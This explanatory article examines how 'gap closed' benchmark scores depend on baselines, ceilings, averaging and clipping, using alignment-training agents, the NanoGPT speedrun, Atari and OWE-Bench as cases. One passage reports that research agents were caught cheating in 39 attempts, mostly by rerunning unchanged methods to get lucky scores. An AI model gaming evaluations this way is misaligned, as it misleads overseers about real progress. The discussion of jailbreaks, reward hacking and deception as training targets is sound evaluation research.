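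### Ten failures and a perfect score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied AI agents to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours on ways to train a small open model to behave better. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

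The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated a "closed fraction":

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agents trained it, and the ceiling is a perfect score of 1. Each failure's overall score combines the fractions of the gap closed between baseline and ceiling. The best scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Deception reached 82%.

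These scores leave out side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly harmed a model's general knowledge, math or instruction following, but their tests would detect only drops of roughly 11 points or more. Instruction following got worse under all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five cases.

The same result can look quite different depending on whether the ceiling is assumed or measured. In a further test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on safety audits, which is an assumed ceiling. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. If the released model's measured score were the ceiling, the agent would have closed about 90% of the gap (65/72).

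### Errors in labels and graders

Faulty grading can make a perfect score impossible, as can mistakes in the answer key. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts only "4" and therefore marks "$4.00" wrong.

If such errors limit scores on a benchmark to 0.9, a model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score (0.3/0.5) but 75% of the attainable gap (0.3/0.4). The effect is larger when the baseline is higher: from 0.8, even a flawless model would close only half of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues allowed baselines of up to 0.9, which would leave no room for improvement on this benchmark.

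PGR is less vulnerable to this problem. Suppose a share e of the labels on a two-answer test are wrong, and models find those questions no easier or harder than the others. A model with true accuracy a gets credit for right answers where the label is right, and for wrong answers where the label is wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

This linear change of scale affects all three scores in PGR equally, so it cancels. With 10% of labels wrong, true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% become 58%, 66% and 74%, and PGR is 0.5 in both cases. The change does not cancel in the closed fraction, because its ceiling stays at 1 when the other scores shift. Label errors still make PGR somewhat less reliable, because the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 and random noise has a larger effect.

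Recent audits have found many errors in some benchmarks and few in others. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) studied 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Land and Bikel looked for questions where stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the answer key, and flagged about 5% of the questions they analysed. For one flagged question, the answer key's preferred reply claimed that women should take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

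The flagged share was below 1% in several sets of math questions, but 7% to 21% across the parts of RewardBench 2 and 1% to 32% across those of RM-Bench. Wen and colleagues used both benchmarks in their tests. Some flagged labels are correct, because strong models sometimes agree on a tempting wrong answer. An AI reviewer judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer.

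Other audits also relied on AI models. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that automated reviewers flagged 279 of 1,047 medical calculation questions (26.6%) as likely errors. But the count can depend heavily on the reviewer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) picked out 450 suspicious pairs from a test set of 8,552 human preferences between chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, but only 38 remained when two other models also had to agree.

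Correcting a benchmark's errors can change models' ranking as well as their scores. In one case from *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), revising a benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

None of these audits covered the safety benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, so the 0.9 above is only an illustration. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark by hand and required their labels to be correct. This check would catch a badly flawed benchmark, but if 5% of the labels are wrong, 25 random examples will contain no error 28% of the time (0.95²⁵).

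The attainable maximum is not a firm limit either, because a model that has learned the mistakes in an answer key can score higher than one that gets every question right. Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

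### The geometric mean

Chen and colleagues combined the closed fractions for each failure by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Closed fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.20. If a method leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline, the method's whole score is 0.

Chen and colleagues chose this measure to reward methods that improve every benchmark. In one of their experiments, agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but scored −12% and 2% on two others that the agents had not worked on. The ordinary average of the three is 20%, which looks like modest progress, but the score under their measure is 0.

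A single score can still hide large differences between benchmarks. The best method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score of 26% implies that it closed about 8% on the third.

Ranking methods by geometric mean has another advantage when the ceilings are uncertain, because correcting one benchmark's ceiling doesn't change the ranking. The correction multiplies every method's closed fraction on that benchmark by the same factor, so all the geometric means also change by a common factor. With an arithmetic mean, the correction can change the ranking, as the following example shows. Here the correction raises closed fractions on benchmark 2 by a quarter, as it would if the baseline were 0.5 and the true maximum were 0.9 instead of an assumed 1.

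| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, ceiling of 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| Method B, ceiling of 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.37 |
| Method A, corrected ceiling | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.39 |
| Method B, corrected ceiling | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.431 | 0.41 |

Method A has the higher ordinary average before the correction and method B has it afterwards, but B has the higher geometric mean both times.

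The disadvantage is that small errors near the baseline can change the overall score a lot. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average. If a model gets half of them right both before and after training, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the closed fraction has a standard error of about 0.10. A method that has no effect on that benchmark could easily score 0.05 or −0.05. If it closes 0.9 of the gap on two other benchmarks, its overall score is 0.34 in the first case and 0 in the second.

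Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. They considered the plain geometric mean too harsh, because a single behaviour on which the model was already nearly perfect, and so had little room to improve, could bring the whole score to 0. They instead multiplied the geometric mean over the behaviours that improved by the share of behaviours that improved. On this measure, the agents' best methods scored 22% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 39% for a 72-billion-parameter model.

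This version can penalise a real improvement. A method that closes 0.4 of the gap on five of the ten behaviours scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If it also closes 0.01 of the gap on a sixth, its score drops to 0.13.

### The best of 150 methods

For each failure, the headline score is that of the best of roughly 150 methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the score upwards, because the top method is likely to have been lucky as well as good. If 150 methods all had a true score of 40%, and each measurement had a standard error of 5 points, the highest measured score would average about 53%. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because the methods differ in quality.

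Some agents tried to exploit this luck. Chen and colleagues monitored the agents and caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from the 39 attempts.

A fairer test uses measurements that were not used to choose the method. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also audited four methods from different parts of the ranking. An AI model held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and a judge rated the results from 1 (safest) to 10.

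| Audit rating (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked methods achieved nearly all of the improvement, and the top method for deception did no better than the middle one. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to show whether the benefits level off. But the deception results show that a positive score doesn't always mean better behaviour, since the method near the bottom had closed a little of the gap on the benchmarks but was significantly worse than the original model in the audit.

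Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. These researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. For sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

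Picking the best of more attempts gave the agents an advantage, but it can't explain a difference as large as the one for jailbreaks. If all methods had a true score of 40%, as in the example above, the best of seven (the number of human ideas for jailbreaks) would average about 47%, only six points below the best of 150.

The bigger problem is that the agents could see their scores and revise their methods, whereas the researchers submitted each idea once. The scoring rule makes feedback especially valuable, because an idea that fails on one benchmark scores 0 even if it does well on the rest. An agent can see which benchmark is lowering its score and work on that. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above 0.

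Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of agents and people. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have more time, resources and incentive to develop strong ideas. They also gave agents a human idea as a starting point in 30 runs, and the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

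## The NanoGPT speedrun: the best human record as ceiling

Unlike a perfect score, a record is a result that somebody has reached and somebody may beat. The NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, is a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as efficiently as possible. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. On the main track, contestants compete on training time. On another track, they compete on the number of training steps, each of which adjusts the model after it processes a batch of text. Contestants on this track can't change the model, the data or the batch size, so they mostly work on the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments.

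Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 attempts at the step-count track by 18 AI models working without human help. Each agent had eight H200 processors and no internet access, and the longest attempts lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a working training program and knew only that a better method existed. To claim a result, an agent had to train its model eight times with different random seeds (which fix the random choices made in training) and get an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect set this threshold slightly below 3.28 so that an agent had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck.

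Prime Intellect reports each model's best result as a "share of the human record gap closed". The starting program takes 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600, so the gap is 690 steps. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 564/690, or 81.7%, of the gap. The table lists the step counts and published scores of seven models from Prime Intellect's results page, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, and adds what the scores would be with a different baseline, record or unit.

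| Model | Steps | Published score | Baseline of 3,250 | Record of 2,400 | Speed instead of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 80.6% | 63.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 50.8% | 41.6% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 49.2% | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 35.7% | 30.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 32.0% | 27.9% | 30.7% |
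| GLM 5.2 | 3,150 | 20.3% | 15.4% | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 6.5% |

### Which baseline?

The 3,250 in the table is the contest's figure for the same starting program. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models*, a 2026 study of a new optimizer, suggests that Prime Intellect's figure is higher because its threshold is stricter. The ten public runs at 3,250 steps have an average loss of 3.27866, which is below 3.28 but 0.00007 above Prime Intellect's threshold.

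This tiny difference in loss has a large effect on GPT-5.5's score. GPT-5.5 saved 56 steps from a baseline of 3,290 but only 16 from a baseline of 3,250, so its score falls from 8.1% to 2.5%. Fable 5 loses about one percentage point, as the sensitivity formulas predict for a high score. Fable 5's score is therefore 10 times GPT-5.5's with the published baseline of 3,290 and 33 times with 3,250. Changing the record would not affect these ratios.

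*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) started its agents from a different baseline, a program that needed 3,325 steps, counted until the loss first reached 3.28. GPT-5.5 would score 12.6% against that baseline.

Prime Intellect's choice of 3,290 is reasonable, since the agents' results had to meet the same standard. The ceiling should meet it too, but Prime Intellect took 2,600 from a proposed entry that the contest had not yet accepted. If the record program also needed 40 more steps to meet the stricter standard, the ceiling would be 2,640 and Fable 5 would score 86.8%.

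### Steps or speed

As with the sorting program's seconds and runs per hour, the score changes if speed, which is proportional to 1/steps, replaces the step count. For a result of s steps, with baseline b and record c, the gap-closed score in speed is

(1/s − 1/b) / (1/c − 1/b) = [(b − s)/(b − c)] × c/s = G × c/s

For Fable 5, this is 81.7% × 2,600/2,726, or 78.0%. The unit matters little here because the baseline is only 27% above the record. Every result between the two marks has a c/s between 0.79 and 1, and the two scores differ by at most 5.9 percentage points. (The difference is largest at s = √(bc), or about 2,925 steps, which happens to be close to Opus 5's result.)

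The main track covers a much wider range, and the unit matters a lot there. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 86 seconds in March 2026. Later entries brought the record down to 39.9 seconds. With 45 minutes as the baseline and 39.9 seconds as the ceiling, the March result closed 98% of the gap when measured in seconds but only 46% when measured in speed.

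In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds, which made the record six times faster. The method uses idle processors to build a large table of which words tend to follow which phrases in the training data, and gives the model the most likely next words as hints. With 6.7 seconds as the ceiling, the March result's score drops from 46% to 8% when measured in speed, but only from 98% to 97% when measured in seconds, so the score in seconds barely reflects the improvement in the record.

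### Where the record stands

The step-count record has also moved quickly. In May 2026, the best human result was 2,990 steps and an AI agent had reached 2,930, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the record was 2,690 by July and that its own method reached the target in 2,635. The 2,600-step claim followed by August, and as of early December nobody appears to have published a lower count.

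The next table scores Fable 5's 2,726 steps against each of these results, with the baseline kept at 3,290. The comparison is approximate because the results did not all have to pass the same statistical test.

| Ceiling | Steps | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result, May 2026 | 2,990 | 188% |
| AI agent's record, May 2026 | 2,930 | 157% |
| Record in July 2026 | 2,690 | 94% |
| Hu and colleagues' result | 2,635 | 86% |
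| Claimed record, August 2026 | 2,600 | 82% |
| A possible future record | 2,400 | 63% |

Fable 5's result would have been far above human level if the ceiling were the human record from May, but it falls short of the human record as it stood three months later.

The agent that held the record in May also makes the label "human record" less clear. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and borrowed heavily from methods people had published on the contest's website. Contestants build on one another's entries, so later human records may in turn draw on agents' work.

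The May experiment also suggests that the agents gained a lot from reading other people's entries. In May, GPT-5.5 could see the public entries and reached 2,950 steps, which would be 49% on the August scale. In August it worked offline and scored 8%. It also had much more time and computing power in May, so internet access may explain only part of the difference. But when Prime Intellect required the May agents to come up with new ideas, they did not improve on the baseline.

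### Equal steps, unequal work

A score of 50% can represent much less than half the work. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first 24 hours and another 284 in the following 7.7 days, so the second half of its progress took almost eight times as long as the first.

Human progress has been uneven as well. METR used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to help classify the 77 records that 36 contributors had set on the main track by March 2026. One question was how deep each idea was:

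- Shallow ideas include installing a newer version of a software library or adjusting a setting.
- Moderate ideas take some expertise to adapt, such as a schedule for changing the batch size during training.
- Deep ideas are new, or apply something from another field in a way that isn't obvious.
- Breakthroughs are new research that others adopt widely. METR's example is the optimizer Muon, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used.

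Training became 31 times faster over this period, and shallow and moderate ideas together account for a factor of about 21. Since speedups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5 (31/21). Switching to a newly released library called FlexAttention made training about 30% faster, although the contestant mostly just moved existing code over to it.

The size of an improvement is therefore a poor guide to how inventive it was. In Brunborg's list of records, an upgrade of the PyTorch software library saved 4.2 seconds (from 178 to 173.8), while Paired Head Attention, which METR describes as a novel mechanism with no clear precedent, saved 3.5 seconds (from 112.7 to 109.2). Paired Head Attention saved the larger percentage, 3.1% compared with 2.4%, because training was already faster when it was introduced.

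METR's classification covers the main track, where contestants can gain from faster software. Software that speeds up each step doesn't reduce the number of steps, so the mix of ideas on the step-count track is probably different. The classification also depends on judgement and leaves out failed attempts.

Hours of work might measure difficulty better than inventiveness does. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% of speedup, much of it spent on ideas that failed. METR considers the figure very uncertain.

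If every 1% took the same effort, the natural scale would be the logarithm of the step count. Fable 5 would then have closed ln(3,290/2,726)/ln(3,290/2,600), or 80%, of the gap. But 16 hours is an average over the contest's history, which can't show whether the last few percent were harder than the first. In a separate study of the cost of AI research, METR (2026) says it is difficult to judge how large agents' contributions to such contests are relative to human effort.

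Work that takes a person months may also be quick for a model that has read about it, and METR points out that ideas from the contest may be in the models' training data. In the August experiment, Prime Intellect found that no run produced a fundamentally new method, and that almost every model found the same winning ideas. The better models tested these ideas more carefully, repeating borderline experiments, retrying ideas that had failed with an earlier version of the program, and removing parts that no longer helped. Fable 5's 81.7% score therefore shows that it could find and combine known kinds of improvement without looking them up, but not that it could have invented 81.7% of them.

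### Picking the best run

The scores also depend on how many attempts each model had and how long those attempts lasted. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued the best one if it looked promising. Two runs of the same model with the same software typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, which is 7.8 percentage points of the gap.

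This makes it possible to estimate how much picking the best run raises the score. If results are normally distributed and 54 steps is the average difference between two runs, the standard deviation is about 48 steps (54/1.13). The best of three runs would then be about 41 steps better than the average run, which would add 5.9 points to the score. The best of eight would be about 68 steps better, which would add 9.9 points.

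The estimate applies to the scores after 24 hours. How much early luck affects the final score depends on whether slower runs would have caught up, which nobody can know for runs that Prime Intellect stopped. A lucky first day could also give a model more time. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days, and GPT-5.5's lasted 1.1 days.

| Model | Score after 24 hours | Final score | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
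| Claude Fable 5 | 40.6% | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.5% | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 27.5% | 33.6% | 3.4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

After a day, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, which is less than the typical difference between two runs of the same model. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was 224 steps, far too large to be explained by variation between runs. Opus 4.8 was behind GPT-5.6 Sol Pro after a day but ahead of it after three, so even when models are given equal time, their ranking can depend on how much time that is. One can instead fix the score and compare how long each model takes to reach it, which gives a time-to-match ratio.

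### Atari: from one tester to the world record

Researchers who train programs to play Atari games had similar trouble using human scores as a ceiling. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind tested its program DQN on 49 games and compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. On a human-normalised scale, with random play at 0% and the tester at 100%, DQN scored about 2,500% in Video Pinball and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge. By 2020 DeepMind's program MuZero had a median score of about 2,000% across 57 games.

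These scores compare programs with one tester who had limited practice, so they don't show that the programs were better than the best humans. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) proposed human world records as the ceiling instead. The median record is about 4,400% on the tester's scale, so a program that scores 1,000% in a game with that record has closed 1,000/4,400, or 23%, of the gap between random play and the record. The study concluded that earlier claims of superhuman play might not be accurate.

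The same percentage on the tester's scale also means different things in different games. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the best possible score is 21, with no points lost. Using the earlier scores for random play (−20.7) and the human tester (14.6), a perfect player reaches (21 + 20.7)/(14.6 + 20.7), or 118%. In Video Pinball, 118% would be a small fraction of what DQN achieved.

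World records are not a perfect ceiling either. The record holder may have practised for years and played for many hours in a single session, while researchers often stop a program's game after a fixed time. In games where points accumulate without limit, a program with a short time limit might be unable to match the record however well it plays.

### Reporting progress towards a moving record

Researchers who use a record as the ceiling should choose it, preferably before the experiment begins, and use it for every result in the series. If a later model beats that record, its score should not be clipped at 100%. Intology, a company that builds AI research agents, uses fixed reference points in its NanoGPT-Bench, which measures how much of five months of human progress agents can recover. Because those five months are already over, new records can't change the result, which Prime Intellect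 reports was less than 10%.

The record also needs a date and a short description of who or what set it, whether the organisers had accepted it, and whether it passed the same test as the new results. "The human record" meant 2,990 steps in May 2026 and 2,600 in August, and the second figure was still only a claim.

Finally, researchers should publish the raw values: the baseline, the record, and each run's result and duration, including runs they didn't continue. If the record falls to 2,400 steps, anyone can then convert Fable 5's old score by multiplying it by the old headroom and dividing by the new one (81.7% × 690/890 = 63.4%). Prime Intellect published its step counts, the baseline and the record, along with a log of the individual runs, so readers can calculate scores using another baseline or the median run.

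## OWE-Bench: averaging tasks whose ceilings are estimated in different ways

Unlike the speedrun, which has one task and one ceiling, OWE-Bench has 26 tasks, each with its own ceiling. The AI data company Mercor published it in November 2026, and its headline number is an average over all the tasks. They include designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database, teaching a small language model chess tactics and working out where a series of earthquakes happened. An AI agent receives a starting solution and has between 4 and 18 hours to improve it. The agent can test its work on a set of practice cases, but a separate program scores the final result on hidden ones.

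Cole and colleagues ran fourteen models eight times on every task, for a total of 2,912 runs. They calculated a gap-closed score for each run, clipped it at 0% and 100%, and averaged the results, weighting every task equally. The table shows the top four models and the lowest-scoring one. "Best of eight" counts only a model's best run on each task.

| Model | Average score | 95% interval | Best of eight |
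|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | 46.2–63.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | 36.5–51.9% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6% | 36.0–47.1% | 58.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | 34.3–48.0% | 57.1% |
| Inkling | 1.1% | 0.5–1.8% | 3.8% |

The intervals for the top two models overlap, but both models did the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison is more precise. In that comparison, Fable 5.2 leads by 10.4 points, with an interval of 3.7 to 17.1. All these intervals mainly reflect how much scores vary from task to task, and their calculation assumes the ceilings are exact. An error in a ceiling affects every run on that task, so running the models more often would not reduce the error.

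### Five kinds of ceiling

The ceilings are meant to estimate what current technology can achieve, but Cole and colleagues set them in five different ways. They give the average score of all fourteen models on each of 21 of the tasks. The last column groups those averages by kind of ceiling, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | Example of what scores 100% | Average score |
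|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Solving all 1,000 hidden chess puzzles, twice | 27% (5) |
| Engineering bound | 6 | Getting 95% of the way to an estimated limit of 211,758 payment events per second | 21% (5) |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | Designing concrete buildings that cost 0.37% less than the best known designs | 30% (4) |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | Cutting a graphics library's instruction count by a factor of 6.64, the estimate of a cost model | 25% (5) |
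| Target set by the task's authors | 2 | Earning 100 points in simulated flights, a cap the authors calibrated by hand | 27% (2) |

The averages are fairly similar, but the ceilings mean very different things. In one task, an agent has to recognise faults in machine bearings from their vibrations. Guessing gives an accuracy of 12.5%, the best known method reaches 36%, and the ceiling is 37.5%. A method with 30% accuracy has therefore closed 17.5/25, or 70%, of the gap between guessing and the ceiling. If the ceiling were an exact answer, as in the chess task, it would be 100%, and the same method would have closed only 17.5/87.5, or 20%.

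A ceiling estimated by a model is only as accurate as the model. For the graphics library, the cost model's estimates of the ceiling range from a factor of 3.7 to 8.3, and the chosen ceiling is 6.64. If an agent cuts the instruction count to a third, it has closed ln 3/ln 6.64, or 58%, of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The figure would be 84% with a ceiling of 3.7 and 52% with a ceiling of 8.3.

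Five of the six tasks with engineering bounds also use a different scale. If p is the share of the gap to the bound that a solution has closed, then

score = ln[1/(1 − p)] / ln 20

Closing half the gap scores 23%, and each further halving of what remains adds another 23 points, until a solution that has closed 95% of the gap scores 100%. This rewards the last improvements more than the first, which makes sense if they are harder to find. But a score of 50% on these tasks means the agent has closed 78% of the gap. If Cole and colleagues had set the cutoff at 99% instead of 95%, a solution that now scores 100% could score as little as 65%.

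Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) used similar bounds but a different scale in *SOL-ExecBench*. They calculated the shortest time in which a particular processor could run each of 235 small programs. A program scores 1 if it reaches this limit and 0.5 if it only matches the baseline, so the median score of 0.732 for their AI agent's programs doesn't mean that the agent closed 73% of the gap. Lin and colleagues also warn that simple hardware limits can be far above achievable performance for some operations. OWE-Bench uses such limits for its processor tasks.

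### What the average means

Because the overall score is an average, going from the starting solution to the ceiling counts for 1/26 of the total on every task, whether the task is about chess or earthquakes. The ceiling therefore acts as a hidden weight, because raising it makes each unit of improvement on that task count for less.

The average is still useful for comparing models, because it scores them all against the same marks. Like any gap-closed score, it also stays the same when the tasks' scales change linearly, even if each scale changes differently.

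It is much harder to say what 54.6% is a percentage of. Cole and colleagues write that their scores only roughly compare the remaining room for improvement and "are not percentages of human capability". The scale doesn't mark what a human engineer would achieve, so 100% could be far above that level on one task and below it on another.

Some of the 45.4 points that Fable 5.2 left open may also be unattainable. Its best runs averaged 68.3%, so at least that much of the headroom can be closed. Beyond that, readers depend mostly on the estimated ceilings. Cole and colleagues tried existing public tools on some tasks, and none earned a reward above 0.259, where the ceiling is 1. This shows that the tasks need substantial new work, but not that anyone can reach the ceilings.

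Comparisons between fields have the same weakness. Fable 5.2 averaged about 60% in software, physical engineering and machine learning, but 37.4% in scientific computing. The scientific tasks may be harder, or their ceilings may be more ambitious. Two of the seven scientific tasks use the logarithmic formula, and the fourteen models averaged 6% on one and 10% on the other. A run that scores 10% under this formula has closed 26% of the gap to the bound.

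### Moving one ceiling

Opus 5.5 is 0.4 points ahead of Sol, and changing a single ceiling could reverse their order. In a separate experiment on the concrete-building task, Sol averaged 54.0% and Opus 33.6%. Suppose each model had the same score on this task in the main results, and the ceiling had been set by a design that now scores 60%. Without clipping, Sol's score on the task would rise to 54.0/0.6 = 90.0% and Opus's to 33.6/0.6 = 56.0%. Since each task is 1/26 of the average, Sol's average would rise by 36/26, or 1.4 points, and Opus's by 22.4/26, or 0.9. Sol would then lead by 42.6% to 42.5%.

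Lowering the ceiling to 60% is a big change, but the estimates for the graphics library vary enough that they would allow one nearly as large. The order of the two models also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If each of the four fields counted equally, instead of each task, Sol would lead 42.1% to 41.4%.

With fewer tasks, a much smaller change is enough. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of video game that keep running while the model decides what to do. It divided the progress in each game by a fixed target, such as 25 pipes in a game called Bird, and averaged the results. The next table shows the top two models' scores and what they would be if the target in Bird were 23 pipes, assuming that no single play of Bird reached 23.

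| Model | Bird, target of 25 | Average of six games | Bird, target of 23 | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux 27B | 9.2% | 16.6% | 10.0% | 16.8% |
| Clef 27B | 36.8% | 16.3% | 40.0% | 16.9% |

Clef is now in first place, although the models' play has not changed. A geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used for their alignment benchmarks, would have kept the two models in the same order. Pan and colleagues say their normalisation provides "a shared scale, not equal difficulty".

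First place in OWE-Bench is much more secure. A single task can contribute at most 3.8 points (100/26) to the difference between two models, so an error in one ceiling could not eliminate Fable 5.2's lead of 10.4 points. Fable 5.2 also leads in all four fields, so it would stay first however they were weighted. The time limit matters more, since Astra led by 27.6% to 22.1% when agents had only an eighth of the usual time.

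### What clipping hides

At the lower end, clipping hides whether an agent did damage. The starting aircraft earns a reward of 0.227, and an invalid design earns 0. The unclipped score for an invalid design would be

(0 − 0.227) / (1 − 0.227) = −29%

Clipping turns this into 0%, which is also the score for handing back the starting design unchanged.

On 17 of the 26 tasks, an invalid submission earns the same reward as the starting solution, so this difference is lost even before clipping. An agent that breaks the payment system therefore scores the same as one that leaves it alone, although a company relying on the system would care a great deal which happened.

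Clipping has little effect on the averages. A model that submitted invalid work on every task would average −2.6% without clipping, instead of 0%. The difference could matter only for the weakest models. Inkling averaged 1.1% and never beat the baseline on six tasks, so its unclipped average might be negative.

Some benchmarks allow negative scores, which keeps bad results visible. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) clips at −1 instead of 0. If the headroom is less than 0.10, it scores the raw gain rather than the share of the gap closed. This avoids dividing by a tiny number, but the score jumps at the threshold. A gain of 0.05 scores 0.5 if the headroom is 0.10, but 0.05 if the headroom is 0.09. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, subtracts points for harmful decisions and has no lower limit, because a floor at zero would hide the behaviour the deductions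 are meant to catch.

Clipping at the upper end hides differences between good solutions. This has probably had little effect on the main results so far. On the aircraft task, for example, only one of 112 attempts reached the ceiling. But similar limits already cause problems on the practice cases. Every solution to the bearing task got a perfect practice score, so an agent couldn't use those scores to choose between its attempts. Cole and colleagues used the raw rewards to study how well practice scores identify the best attempt, because clipping can make unequal attempts tie.

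The same will happen on the hidden cases if models keep improving. A building that costs 0.37% less than the best known design and one that costs 5% less would both score 100%. One alternative is to let scores exceed 100% and raise the ceiling from time to time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this when comparing versions of the Beam model, using a stronger model's score as the ceiling. It cautions that average scores are directly comparable only if they use the same set of reference scores.

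### How the ceiling decides which tasks remain

Ceilings also helped determine which tasks are in the benchmark. About 400 candidate tasks passed the automated checks, and Cole and colleagues accepted 26. One of the tests was difficulty: they rejected a task in its current form if a leading model, averaged over three attempts, got two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. With a baseline of b and an average result of s, a task passes only if its ceiling c satisfies

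c > b + 1.5(s − b)

So a task can pass because models do badly on it, or because its ceiling is very high.

This filter favours tasks whose ceilings are too high. Suppose that the best attainable improvement on a task is 85 units and a model achieves 60. The model has closed 71% of the true gap, so the task is too easy. The filter removes it if the task's author correctly estimates the ceiling at 85 or underestimates it at 75. If the author overestimates it at 95, the model appears to have closed only 63% of the gap, and the filter keeps the task. Among tasks near the threshold, those that remain will tend to have overestimated ceilings, and their scores will be too low. The filter may also help explain why average scores are so similar across the five kinds of ceiling, since it removed high-scoring tasks whatever their ceilings were based on.

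The choice of scale has a similar effect. Under the logarithmic formula, a model reaches the two-thirds threshold only when it has closed 86% of the gap to the bound. A model that closes 75% of the gap scores 46%, so the task stays in the benchmark, but on a linear scale it would be excluded.

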